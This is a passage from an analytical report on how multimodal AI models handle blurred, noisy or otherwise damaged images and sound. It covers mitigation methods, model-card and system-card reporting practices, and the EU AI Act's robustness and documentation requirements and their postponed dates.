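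The explanation is less certain than the counts. On the GQA images that Zhu and colleagues checked, the restoring network did not bring the vectors closer to the clean ones, so some of the harm may come from poor restoration rather than from an unprepared readout. Extra training also helped, since retraining LLaVA-1.5 on restored clean images alone produced 0.53 of the 0.85 points gained on GQA.

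### Training on the expected damage

Several methods put the correction inside the model, which avoids a separate restoration step. *Robust Vision-Language Models via Manifold-Adversarial Adapters* adds small trainable modules to a frozen image encoder, with almost no effect on speed. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* masks or adds noise to some image vectors during training and makes the model recover clean ones. The finished model runs without this step, so it needs no additional compute.

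The simplest method is augmentation, which means adding damaged copies of the images to the training data. Fu and colleagues tested it on a driving planner that first learns by imitating recorded drives. A third of the training inputs were clean, a third blurred and a third dimmed to half brightness. Some planners then went through reinforcement learning on ordinary images:

| Training | Clean score | Average drop under blur and dimming |
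|---|---|---|
| Imitation, clean images only | 86.83 | 2.20 |
| Imitation with augmentation | 86.82 | 0.38 |
| Clean imitation, then reinforcement learning | 91.02 | 2.42 |
| Augmented imitation, then reinforcement learning | 91.05 | 0.84 |

Augmentation removed more than four fifths of the drop without lowering the clean score, but it hardly helped with other kinds of damage. In the training run where Fu and colleagues measured this, the average drop under motion blur, JPEG compression and noise fell by 0.61 points, almost entirely because of motion blur. A carmaker that wants protection against compression would have to train on compression. Dimming and blur were each useful in training. Without blur, the drop under blur was 1.96 points larger, and without dimming, the clean score was 0.41 lower.

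Reinforcement learning then added 0.46 points to the augmented planner's drop, though its score under blur still rose from 86.29 to 89.65 because the planner had become so much better overall. The added loss is more worrying than its size suggests, because under blur the planner lost points for collisions and time to collision and recovered some by making faster progress. A developer that tests robustness after the imitation stage but not again before release would miss this.

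Choosing a different model may help as much as engineering does. Using a planner with 8 billion parameters instead of 2 billion reduced the drop under blur by 1.89 points, about as much as augmentation did, although the two planners also differed in their initial training. Among released models, the average loss under blur and dimming ranged from about 1 point to more than 7. Among the setups that left the clean score unchanged, Fu and colleagues got the smallest drop, 0.31 points, by combining the larger model with augmentation and retraining its vision-language part on damaged images too. Retraining that part on clean images alone made severe blur and dimming slightly more harmful.

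### Sending inputs to different models

Routing chooses a model for each input according to the kind of damage. It can help only when which model does better depends on the damage, as it does with Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, where Qwen does better under visual noise. In the invented mix from the previous section, a router that sent every noisy input to Qwen and the rest to Flash would get 74.7 percent right, compared with 72.4 percent for Flash alone.

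Real routers make mistakes. If this one misjudged a fifth of the noisy inputs and a fifth of the others, accuracy would be 73.6 percent, which keeps about half the gain from routing. The deployer would also have to pay for and maintain two models, plus the classifier that chooses between them. A deployer that can afford the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro has no reason to route between the other two. It is also unclear which model should get a picture that is both noisy and blurred, since separate results for noise and blur don't predict the result for both together.

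### Weighting sensors by reliability

A system with several sensors can rely less on one that is working badly. Palo, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence*, built such a system for hospital data. Each source $m$, such as an X-ray or an ECG, produces an estimate $\mu_m$ of a hidden quantity with a precision $\tau_m$, which is high when the estimate is narrow. A small network also gives the source a reliability weight $r_m$ between 0 and 1. The combined estimate is

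$$\mu = \frac{\sum_m r_m \tau_m \mu_m}{1 + \sum_m r_m \tau_m}$$

where the sums run only over the sources that are present, and the 1 comes from a neutral starting assumption centred on zero. Suppose an X-ray gives 2 and an ECG gives −1, both with precision 4. With full weight on each, the result is about 0.44. If the ECG's weight falls to 0.1, the result is about 1.41, much closer to the X-ray.

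Palo and colleagues tested how often the system, when predicting death within 48 hours, ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. When some sources were missing, it did so 79.8 percent of the time, compared with 78.3 percent for Flex-MoE, a model that routes each case through specialised parts of one network. When the sources were present but damaged, Flex-MoE scored 85.9 percent and the system 85.6, a difference within the variation between training runs. In their breakdown on validation data, training on incomplete data accounted for more of the gain with missing sources than the weights did.

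The weights were unreliable. On a second task, detecting an enlarged heart, the average weight on laboratory values fell, as it should, from 0.37 to 0.11 as random numbers replaced them. But the weight on the ECG fell from 0.45 to 0.36 under moderate noise and rose to 0.51 under severe noise, so the system relied on the ECG most when the ECG was noisiest. The network had not been trained on damaged inputs or rewarded for recognising them. Training it in this way might help, but the system would then depend on the training damage resembling the damage in use.

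### Abstaining and handing over to a person

The last option is for the system to decline to answer. In another experiment, Wang and Nalisnick gave models 1,000 photographs of animals and vehicles with increasing noise, blur or pixelation. They added one sentence telling the models to reply "unknown" if a picture was ambiguous. The models rejected more pictures as the damage increased, and were much more accurate on those they still answered. This takes the deployer almost no work to set up, although for some older models the result depended on the wording.

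On photographs of galaxies, accuracy fell for those that human volunteers found hard to classify, but letting the model abstain barely helped. Wang and Nalisnick suggest predicting whether abstention will help by having the model describe the same image 20 times and measuring how much the descriptions differ, which requires no labelled data. The descriptions varied for noisy photographs but not for ambiguous galaxies. The researchers suspect that the models lacked the specialist knowledge to detect the ambiguity. If so, abstention could also fail in a field like medicine.

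Models that combine sound, video and text are also poor at judging when to abstain. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026) replaced one or more inputs with unrelated material, such as the sound of a bell in a clip of a dog. When they replaced all three, human annotators judged that about 98 percent of the questions called for abstention. The best models abstained on about 80 percent and two models on less than 20 percent, and confidence stayed high. With two inputs replaced, models abstained too often. Contradictory inputs are a harsher test than ordinary noise, but a mismatched soundtrack can occur in real use.

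Whether to hand a case over depends on cost. Let $p$ be the probability that the model is right, $k$ the cost of a wrong answer, $h$ the cost of a person's time and $e$ the person's own error rate. Handing over is cheaper when

$$p < 1 - e - \frac{h}{k}$$

If an error costs a dollar, a review costs 10 cents and reviewers are wrong 5 percent of the time, the system should send a reviewer any case in which the model is less than 85 percent likely to be right. But reviewers get the same damaged input. If that raises their error rate to 20 percent, the threshold falls to 70 percent. The rule also requires a trustworthy estimate of how likely the model is to be right, and Kang and colleagues found that damage makes models' stated confidence less trustworthy.

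Handing over protects people from wrong answers but makes them wait. If the system mostly hands over poor photographs, customers with poor cameras will get slower service than everyone else, and the deployer should measure that delay separately.

### Comparing whole systems

If these parts can change which model is best, the deployer has to compare complete systems. In the speech results under loud background noise, Whisper made fewer errors than Parakeet without the denoiser, but many more after denoising. A deployer who tested only the recognisers would have picked the wrong one for a product that denoises its recordings.

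A supplier's figures for a separate part are not enough to judge whether it will help in a particular system. *Too Good to Be True* (De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) reports that word error rates for denoised speech depend heavily on the recogniser used, so a gain measured with one recogniser may not appear with another. Average gains can also hide harm to some users. Chondhekar and colleagues cite work in which denoising introduced or increased demographic bias in speech recognition.

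For each condition $c$, the comparison has to count wrong answers and also the inputs that a system returns or hands over. Let $w_{s,c}$ be the share of inputs that system $s$ answers wrongly, $b_{s,c}$ the share it doesn't answer, and $h_c$ the cost of each unanswered one, including the customer's time and any later error by a reviewer. With $q_c$ and $k_c$ as in the earlier cost formula and $t_s$ for the system's running cost per input, the expected cost is

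$$t_s + \sum_c q_c\,(k_c\,w_{s,c} + h_c\,b_{s,c})$$

The shares $q_c$ have to describe inputs as they leave the camera or microphone, before any check or restoration. Without the second term in the brackets, a system could score well by refusing every difficult input. A system that answers 60 percent of its inputs and gets 95 percent of those right answers only 57 percent of requests correctly.

Each optional part doubles the number of systems to test. Three models, each with or without a quality check, a denoiser and a rejection prompt, make 24 systems, and each must be tested on both clean and damaged inputs. A deployer can reduce the number of tests by adding one part at a time to its two or three leading models and keeping only the parts that help, though it may then miss parts that help only in combination.

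Some parts of the system around the model are already there without anyone having chosen them. Chondhekar and colleagues began their study because the operating systems on many of their customers' devices apply noise suppression by default. A deployer that tests with clean files on a server will miss this step. Two clinics that use the same recogniser may also get different error rates because their computers process the sound differently.

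## What the documentation should report

A clinic can tell that its computers process sound differently from the test setup only if the recogniser's documentation describes that setup. This documentation is usually a model card, or a system card for a larger system. The idea that it should cover poor inputs dates back to the introduction of model cards.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2018) proposed that developers publish a short standard document with every trained model. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) lists nine sections in the proposal, two of which are relevant to damaged inputs. The "Factors" section describes how performance varies with groups of people, instrumentation (such as the camera or microphone) and the environment in which the model runs. The "Quantitative Analyses" section gives separate results for each factor and for combinations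 of factors. For example, a card for a face detector could give the detector's accuracy on pictures taken in dim light, with cheap cameras, and under both conditions together.

Mitchell and colleagues also want the developer to list the factors likely to affect performance and the factors for which the card reports results. If the lists differ, the developer should explain why on the card. Their example is skin type, which matters for face detection but might not yet be labelled in test datasets. For damaged inputs, comparing the lists reveals omissions that a table of results alone would not show. A carmaker that listed fog as relevant but reported results only for blur would have to explain the omission.

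The proposal came with two sample cards for single-task models, a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments. It is much harder to foresee where people will use a general-purpose model, so its developer can't realistically list every factor. But the developer of any model that accepts photographs can foresee blur, noise and compression.

### What current cards contain

Neither the "Vision" section nor the "Robustness" chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is about damaged inputs. "Vision" reports how often the model responded safely when OpenAI sent it forbidden requests that combined text and images. "Robustness" covers jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to override the model's instructions, often by hiding new ones in material the model reads.

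The "robustness" figure in the card, which rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent, is the model's success rate against indirect prompt injection. It does not measure how well the model handles blurred photographs. The other chapters that OpenAI lists before its assessment of dangerous capabilities cover topics such as health, hallucinations, alignment and monitoring, and none of their headings mentions poor images or sound.

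OpenAI used the same two headings in October in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) put the assessment of biological, cyber and self-improvement risks near the front. Mowshowitz's commentary on what is new in that card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), has a section on robustness that is also about jailbreaks.

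Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.2 also gives a lot of space to misuse and dangerous capabilities. The chapters Mowshowitz (2026) goes through in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* include those on biological threats, cybersecurity, safeguards and agent safety. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the areas where the models have improved. A deployer can't tell from such a general claim whether the improvement extends to grainy pictures.

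This emphasis is understandable, because developers now use system cards to account for the gravest risks of their models, and accuracy on a badly lit receipt is a different kind of subject. They put their advice on poor images in customer guides instead, such as Anthropic's warning about images under 200 pixels. These warnings are useful, but customers also need to know whether such an image lowers accuracy by 2 points or 20.

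OpenAI already gives 95 percent confidence intervals for its tests of known jailbreaks, and warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first released. A table of accuracies on damaged images would also need confidence intervals and a warning about any such differences in model version.

### What studies of documentation have found

*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten model cards with 26 AI ethics guidelines and three documentation frameworks. Five of the cards came from a group of 22 that earlier studies had praised, and five came from the 30 most trending models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. All ten cards described the quality of the data, the training or the results. None explained which factors influence the model's accuracy, although Mitchell and colleagues had proposed a section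 for this.

The guidelines are partly responsible, since only two of the 26 call for these factors. The sample is also a poor guide to multimodal models, because only one of the ten models, the speech recogniser Whisper, takes any input other than text.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 68 papers on how developers report evaluations, then tried to compile a short summary for each of three models from public documents. One was Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, which accepts images, video and sound. Google had published benchmark scores for each type of input, including 70.7 on MMMU for images and 71.5 on EgoSchema for video, but Dhar and colleagues couldn't establish which metric or prompting method Google had used. Gemini Flash 2.0 dates from December 2024, so this is evidence about past practice.

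Dhar and colleagues' case study of Qwen3-4B-Base shows how easily a reader can mistake a feature for a test result. The release blog said that the training data covered 119 languages but did not make clear which of them the developer had tested. Dhar and colleagues went through the cited benchmarks and counted 63 tested languages. Similarly, a model described as accepting photographs may not have been tested on bad ones.

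The summary format that Dhar and colleagues propose would not fix this. It has fields for input types, languages, benchmarks, metrics and prompting, but none for the condition of the inputs. A developer could fill in every field without mentioning blur, and could mention it only in the footnotes.

The largest survey, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), covers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of these results, 96.5 percent lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The basic settings were the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum answer length. Both the developer and an outside party had reported results for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. For these, the outside parties supplied 16.6 percent of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

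Reuel and colleagues also scored each benchmark's documentation against a list of 28 fields. The median score was three fields, or 10.7 percent. It was low partly because many of the fields come from benchmark descriptions that another project generates automatically, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Some of the missing details may exist in papers that the collection didn't cover, but a buyer who relies on leaderboards and published scores will seldom see them.

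For 98.2 percent of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported the same metric, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than their 5 percent threshold. The threshold ignores chance variation, so some of these disagreements mean little. But many of the differences between models on damaged inputs are no bigger than 5 percent, and a deployer who takes one model's score from its developer and another's from a leaderboard may be comparing test setups rather than models.

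Their minimum list of settings also omits everything specific to images. A tester could report the temperature and the answer length without saying whether the software shrank the pictures before or after blurring them. In the LLaVA-1.5 experiment described earlier, that order determined whether blur did much harm.

There is little evidence on whether better documentation changes what people do. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, includes a trial in which one of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had at most 100 words of documentation. The researchers compared these models' weekly downloads with those of similar models whose cards stayed sparse. They called for larger samples before drawing firm conclusions, and noted that one batch of cards appeared just before Thanksgiving, when fewer people download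 models. Downloads are also the wrong measure here, because a good section on damaged inputs could succeed by reducing downloads of a model that is unsuitable for many users.

### What EU law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires some of this information for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as AI for screening job applicants and AI that serves as a safety component in many medical devices. Under Article 13, the provider must give deployers instructions for use that state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for which it has tested the system and which deployers can expect. The instructions must also state "any known and foreseeable circumstances that may have an impact" on that level and, where appropriate, specifications for the input data.

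Annex IV sets out what must go in the technical file that the provider keeps for the authorities. The file must describe the testing procedures, the test data and the metrics for accuracy and robustness, and include test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed.

The Act uses "robustness" in roughly the same sense as Hendrycks and Dietterich. Article 15, which requires robustness, ties the word to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and deals with deliberate attacks under cybersecurity. So a provider could not meet the duty to describe robustness by quoting a success rate against prompt injection.

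The Act doesn't name a set of corruptions or require separate results for each one, so a provider might report a single average and add that poor lighting can reduce accuracy. Article 13 also requires information that is "concise, complete, correct and clear", but a profile of more than a hundred numbers is hard to make both concise and complete.

A company that builds a high-risk product on a general-purpose model must state the product's tested robustness. The model's developer must give the company enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, including the type, format and maximum size of its inputs. For the models with the greatest potential for harm, Article 55 also requires the developer to carry out evaluations and adversarial testing. None of these provisions explicitly requires accuracy figures for damaged inputs. The company could argue that sensitivity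 to blur is a limitation that the developer must disclose, but if the developer disagrees, the company will have to run the tests itself.

### One comparable number

The policy officials whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed wanted clear takeaways because they had little time to piece together technical details. A single robustness score suits readers who need a quick answer. A purchasing department can put it in a spreadsheet next to the price and see which model scores higher without any training. Supporters of a single score can also argue that developers have less freedom when they report a result from a fixed public test than when they describe a model in their own words.

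But developers can still choose which measure to report. In Saxena and colleagues' MMMU-Pro results, InternVL has the lowest mean corruption error, Qwen the lowest relative corruption error and Molmo the smallest worst-case drop. Each developer could therefore truthfully advertise its model as the most robust, based on the same test.

A standards body could prevent this by prescribing the measure, the corruptions and the reference model. The score would still be wrong for many deployers, because it fixes how much each kind of image counts. The invented model B has a lower mean corruption error than A, at 62 percent against 70, but if 90 percent of a deployer's images are clean and 10 percent are blurred, A gets 87.0 percent right and B only 85.2. A prescribed test also gives developers an incentive to train on its corruptions.

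An average also hides which condition is the problem. Dhar and colleagues found this with the safety results for OLMo 2, an open language model. Its developers had published one average over six datasets, 80.6, which didn't show how the model did on any specific risk. Similarly, a deployer whose cameras produce dim images can't tell from an average over 15 corruptions how well a model handles such images.

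The lowest accuracy under any listed condition is a more informative single number. It would be 60 for A and 78 for B, though a rare condition may determine it, as with any worst-case measure.

### The full profile

Supporters of publishing the full profile argue that deployers need a separate accuracy for each condition to calculate expected accuracy or cost. Researchers can also use the profile to calculate most of the summary measures, which do not contain enough information to reconstruct it. Once a developer has run the tests, publishing all the results takes almost no extra work.

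The obvious objection to full tables of results is that few people will read them. The tests by Saxena and colleagues produce 270 accuracies per model, and MLLM-IC has 1,360 combinations of capability and damage, not counting severity levels. In a table that long, some of the largest differences will be due to chance, and a reader who looks only for extremes will tend to find those.

Reuel and colleagues address the problem of length by showing the same records in two ways on their website. Researchers can see the missing settings and the differences between test setups. The default view for other readers replaces these with plain sentences, such as a note that nobody has documented how the tester prompted the model. A profile could do the same, with a data file for those who want to recalculate and a few sentences for everyone else. The people interviewed liked the site, but there were only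 12 of them, and Reuel and colleagues have not yet tested its usability systematically.

They also trace every score through five levels: the family of benchmarks, any composite index, the benchmark, the subset of questions and the metric. In their example, the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH refers to one organisation's reported result on the advanced questions in a 500-question version. Accuracy on damaged inputs would fit this scheme if the type of corruption and its severity defined the subset. "Accuracy under blur" would then always refer to a particular blur at a particular strength.

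Developers can still report selectively with a full profile, because they choose what goes into it. A developer could publish a long table of nearly harmless corruptions, such as JPEG compression at VLM-RobustBench's settings, and leave out the damaging ones.

The two lists that Mitchell and colleagues asked for are a partial remedy, since they require the developer to name the conditions it left out. Publishing the list of conditions before running the tests is a stronger one, but this is not yet common practice. Reuel and colleagues included a field for a link to such a plan, and it was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

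Small developers, by contrast, complain that a long list of required tests favours rich companies. Dhar and colleagues argue that a reporting format should not force developers to run evaluations that need undue computing power. A format can avoid this by letting developers write "not tested", which takes no effort and shows the deployer which tests to run.

### Stated operating conditions

Makers of cameras and measuring instruments state the temperatures at which their products work. Some people propose that AI developers similarly state the input quality at which their models work, along with any known failures. Deployers can act on this information without understanding corruption benchmarks, for example by rejecting images that are too small or improving the lighting. This form of disclosure is also the closest to the wording of the AI Act, which requires information on the expected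 level of performance and the circumstances that affect it.

The difficulty is deciding where the range ends. Suppose a developer counts a model as within its range while it stays within 3 points of its clean accuracy. In the SCEval results for visual noise, Gemini 3 Flash would be within range only up to severity 10, and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus up to severity 50. But at severity 30, Gemini still gets more right than Qwen, 74.5 percent against 72.3. Its range is narrower only because its clean accuracy is higher. A buyer who compared the ranges would wrongly conclude that Qwen is the safer choice for moderately noisy pictures.

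Defining the range by a minimum accuracy avoids this. If the range includes only severities at which a model scores at least 72 percent, both models are within range at severity 30 and outside it at severity 50. Every statement of operating conditions should therefore include the accuracy at the edge of the range.

Critics worry most about false assurance. People check answers less when they read that the input is within limits, and the limits may not be sound. Stating a range assumes that accuracy falls steadily as damage increases, but mild glass blur lowered scores more than strong glass blur did. Ranges for separate kinds of damage also don't cover combinations. A picture could be within the limits for both pixelation and snow and still be far too damaged for the model to handle. The developer can respond by stating only the levels and combinations it has tested, which makes the range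 shorter and less convenient but avoids claiming more than the tests support.

A deployer must also be able to tell whether an input is within range. Pixel dimensions and JPEG quality are easy to check automatically, but cameras don't record benchmark settings such as "severity 30". Developers would have to translate these settings into properties that software can measure, so that a quality check could enforce the limits.

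Developers can also use stated conditions to shift blame. A developer that lists blur, darkness and bad framing as outside the intended range can answer any complaint about them by pointing to that list, even if it knows that many customers, including blind and low-vision people, will send such pictures. This is a reason to require figures for foreseeable conditions outside the range as well. Dhar and colleagues suggest another safeguard, a published procedure for disputing a developer's claims, with a named team and response deadlines.

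These forms of disclosure suit different readers, but the profile is the best basis for the documentation because a developer can produce the other two from it and can't produce it from them. The stated conditions belong at the top, for people who won't open the data file. A single score does little harm as long as the profile is available beside it.

### A specimen entry

This kind of entry can be short. The example below uses the results Kang and colleagues published for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus and marks the items a developer or tester would have to add.

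| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus (tester to add the exact version and the dates of the test) |
| Test | SCEval, 273 questions about video clips and pictures with sound |
| Image resizing | Every model received the same video frames (developer to add any resizing inside the service) |
| Corruption parameters | Visual noise at 10, 30, 50 and 70 on SCEval's scale; other damage at the highest severity (tester to add the formula and random seeds) |
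| Readability check | People rejected about 2 percent of the heavily noisy pictures, but 83 percent of those with the most heavily hidden regions |
| Worst condition | Words missing from the text: 64.1 percent, a drop of 9.5 points |
| Unreliable results | Muted sound and hidden regions, because so many items failed the readability check; combined damage, because the results were irregular |
| Not tested | Damage from real cameras and microphones; the deployer's own compression, resizing or noise suppression |
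| Retest after | A new model version; a change in resizing, prompt or reasoning mode; a new restoration step; a clear change in the logged inputs |
| Corrections | Developer to add a contact and a deadline for replies |

The accuracies follow in a second table. The intervals are approximate and take into account only the number of questions.

| Condition | Accuracy (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
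| Clean | 73.6 | ±5 |
| Visual noise, severity 10 | 73.6 | ±5 |
| Visual noise, severity 30 | 72.3 | ±5 |
| Visual noise, severity 50 | 71.9 | ±5 |
| Visual noise, severity 70 | 70.4 | ±5 |
| Typing errors | 69.6 | ±5 |
| Missing words | 64.1 | ±6 |
| No picture at all | 58.1 | ±6 |

The operating conditions should state that the model gets at least 65 percent of questions right up to severity 70. It scored 70.4 percent under the heaviest noise, but the interval around that score is wide because there were so few questions, and the true figure could be as low as 65. The documentation should also note that the clean score doesn't match the separate figures that Kang and colleagues give for their three collections of questions.

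Without the row for a missing picture, a reader might take a score of 70 percent under heavy noise as proof that the model can interpret very noisy pictures well.

Most of the retest triggers are changes that altered results in the tests described earlier, such as a new version of Gemini Flash or a denoiser in front of a speech recogniser.

An error in the test is also a reason to rerun it and correct the entry. Nineteen days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reran HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and revised the model's results because it had misconfigured the original test. It recorded the date and reason for the revision at the top of the card.

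## Whether robustness should be a condition of release

An accurate, up-to-date model card can document that a model fails on most blurred photographs, but publishing the failure doesn't stop anyone from using the model. A release requirement would keep the model or product off the market until it achieved a certain result on damaged inputs.

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) explains that a testable claim about robustness must specify what is being tested, the test conditions and the result that counts as a pass. A release requirement must specify the same three things. Proposals differ mainly in who chooses the conditions and where the pass mark comes from.

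### Four forms of requirement

- A floor sets a minimum accuracy that the model must reach in every listed condition.
- A no-loss rule requires a new version to be at least as accurate in every listed condition as the version it replaces.
- Proof within stated operating conditions lets the provider choose the range of input quality, but the provider must publish that range and show that the model is accurate enough throughout it.
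- Disclosure alone requires the provider to run the tests and publish the results, however bad they are.

These rules can give opposite verdicts on the same models. Suppose that the invented models A and B are both candidates to replace an older model, O, which is already in use:

| Model | Clean | Blur | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| O (in use) | 84 | 58 | 82 |
| A | 90 | 60 | 85 |
| B | 86 | 78 | 80 |

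| Requirement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| At least 75 percent in every condition | Stopped by blur | Passes |
| No condition worse than O | Passes | Stopped by noise |
| At least 80 percent within stated conditions (clean and noisy pictures) | Passes | Passes |
| Disclosure alone | Passes | Passes |

The floor prevents the release of A, although A is better than O in every condition. If B is unavailable or too expensive, the floor keeps O, the worst model, in use.

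The no-loss rule blocks the release of B because it is 2 points worse than O under noise, although it is 20 points better under blur. If 30 percent of a deployer's pictures are blurred and the rest are clean, B gets 83.6 percent right, A 81.0 and O 76.2. The rule would deny this deployer the best of the three models because of noise that its cameras never produce.

Both models pass only because the provider left blur out of the stated conditions. If blur were included, an 80 percent threshold would block the release of both. A pass therefore means little unless the product rejects blurred pictures or at least warns the user about them. A disclosure requirement would block only a provider that hadn't run the tests.

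If no release may be less robust than the last, the rule needs some tolerance, because two equally robust versions will differ slightly on any finite test. But small losses add up. If each of five releases loses 2 points under noise, the last is 10 points worse than the original. Comparing every release with the same early version prevents this. The rule also can't apply to a first release, and it is easiest to satisfy for a developer whose previous model was not robust.

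A release condition also has to apply to accuracy itself, because a rule that only limits drops can block an improvement. In the driving experiments by Fu and colleagues, reinforcement learning increased the augmented planner's drop but also raised its score under blur, so a rule against larger drops would have blocked the better planner's release. For driving, the rule should probably cover collisions separately, because the planner's larger drop came partly from collisions.

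### The case for a requirement

Buyers usually can't see that a model is weak on damaged images, because system cards from leading developers don't report accuracy on them. A developer that spends money on robustness therefore gains few sales from it. Augmentation made Fu and colleagues' planner much more robust but left its clean score practically unchanged, so nobody comparing clean scores would notice the improvement.

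This is a good argument for compulsory testing, but it doesn't justify requiring a minimum level of robustness. If buyers lack information, publishing the test results gives it to them, and those with good cameras can still choose model A.

Harm to third parties is a stronger reason for a minimum robustness requirement. Pedestrians can't choose the planning model in an approaching car, and few patients choose the software that analyzes their scans. Disclosing a model's robustness helps them only if the deployer acts on the information, and a deployer that bears only part of the consequences of an error has too little reason to do so.

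The earlier choice between Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus shows how large this effect can be. The share of very noisy inputs above which Qwen is better fell from 38 to 6 percent when errors on those inputs did ten times as much harm. If the extra harm falls entirely on other people, a deployer that counts only the harm to itself will choose Gemini when the share is between 6 and 38 percent, even though Qwen would do less harm overall.

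Making deployers pay compensation would also correct this in principle, but compensation comes after the injury, and a victim may struggle to prove that fog on a camera caused it.

Supporters also point to other safety-critical products. In 2024, the US road-safety regulator adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which requires automatic emergency braking to detect pedestrians in darkness as well as in daylight. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires makers of medical software for mobile devices to account for varying levels of light and noise where people use it.

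Both rules apply to finished products with a known purpose, which limits what they show about general models. The braking standard tests a whole car on a track, so the manufacturer can pass with better headlamps, radar or a better model. The test also leaves out much of the input damage discussed here, including that caused by rain and fog, so a car could pass and still fail in the fog and dust that feature in the Tesla investigation. The medical rule covers light and noise in general terms but sets no minimum accuracy.

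### Article 15 of the AI Act

The broadest legal requirement is in the EU's AI Act, but it covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks to "an appropriate level" for as long as they are in use. Providers must state each system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

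Paragraph 4 deals with damaged inputs most directly. It requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies, whether these arise in the system itself or in "the environment in which the system operates" (also reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* site). A provider may achieve this with backup or fail-safe plans, so under the Act, robustness can come from the system around the model.

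Article 15 combines elements of all four forms. It requires an "appropriate level", which is a floor without a number. Its requirement of consistent performance over the lifecycle works somewhat like a no-loss rule for updates, and the declaration of accuracy is disclosure. The fourth, stated operating conditions, comes from the instructions that Article 13 requires.

The EU AI Act makes robustness a condition of release for high-risk systems. Providers have to show compliance through a quality management system and a conformity assessment, according to an account of the Act's technical standards by the JRC, the European Commission's research centre. Owotogbe and colleagues note that a breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

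#### The new dates

These duties don't apply yet because an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 15, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

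Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the date for the uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* gives 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as machinery, toys and lifts.

The amendment also narrows which products the requirement will cover. AI can count as high-risk because it is a safety component of a product. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a safety component is now AI intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance. A camera that stops a factory robot when a person comes near would count, unlike one that only helps the robot pick parts faster.

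The provider determines the system's intended purpose, so it has some influence over whether the system must meet the robustness requirement. Another recital allows the Commission to limit particular duties under the AI Act where product safety law gives equivalent protection. This avoids testing a machine twice for the same risk, but it makes the quality of the product safety law more important.

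### The standard that doesn't exist yet

Article 15 does not specify how accurate a system must be, or under what blur or noise. Lawmakers meant technical standards to supply much of this detail. The European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including accuracy and robustness. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, authorities must presume that a system complying with it meets the corresponding legal requirements, unless they can prove otherwise.

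The draft standard on robustness was prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and robustness". The comment period closed on 6 January 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), the entry by Serbia's standards institute, ISS, for its identical national version. The draft offered "high-level horizontal requirements", which apply to AI systems of every kind, and a method for adapting them to particular uses.

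That draft has since changed. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, listed prEN 18229-2 as a standard on transparency. Accuracy and robustness are now separate projects, planned as EN 18229-4 and EN 18229-5. Both began on 4 August 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry from the German standards body DIN.

Anyone searching for the robustness standard could easily be misled. DIN still lists a draft of prEN 18229-2 under the title "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract describes transparency. The robustness guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, also refers readers to prEN 18229-2. The guide isn't binding and is meant to help providers until the standards are available.

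The timetable for the robustness standard is tight. Another standard under the Act, on quality management systems, took about a year from the start of its comment period. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that it was about to open for comments in October 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October. At the same speed, the robustness draft would have to open for comments around the end of 2026 to be ready by December 2027.

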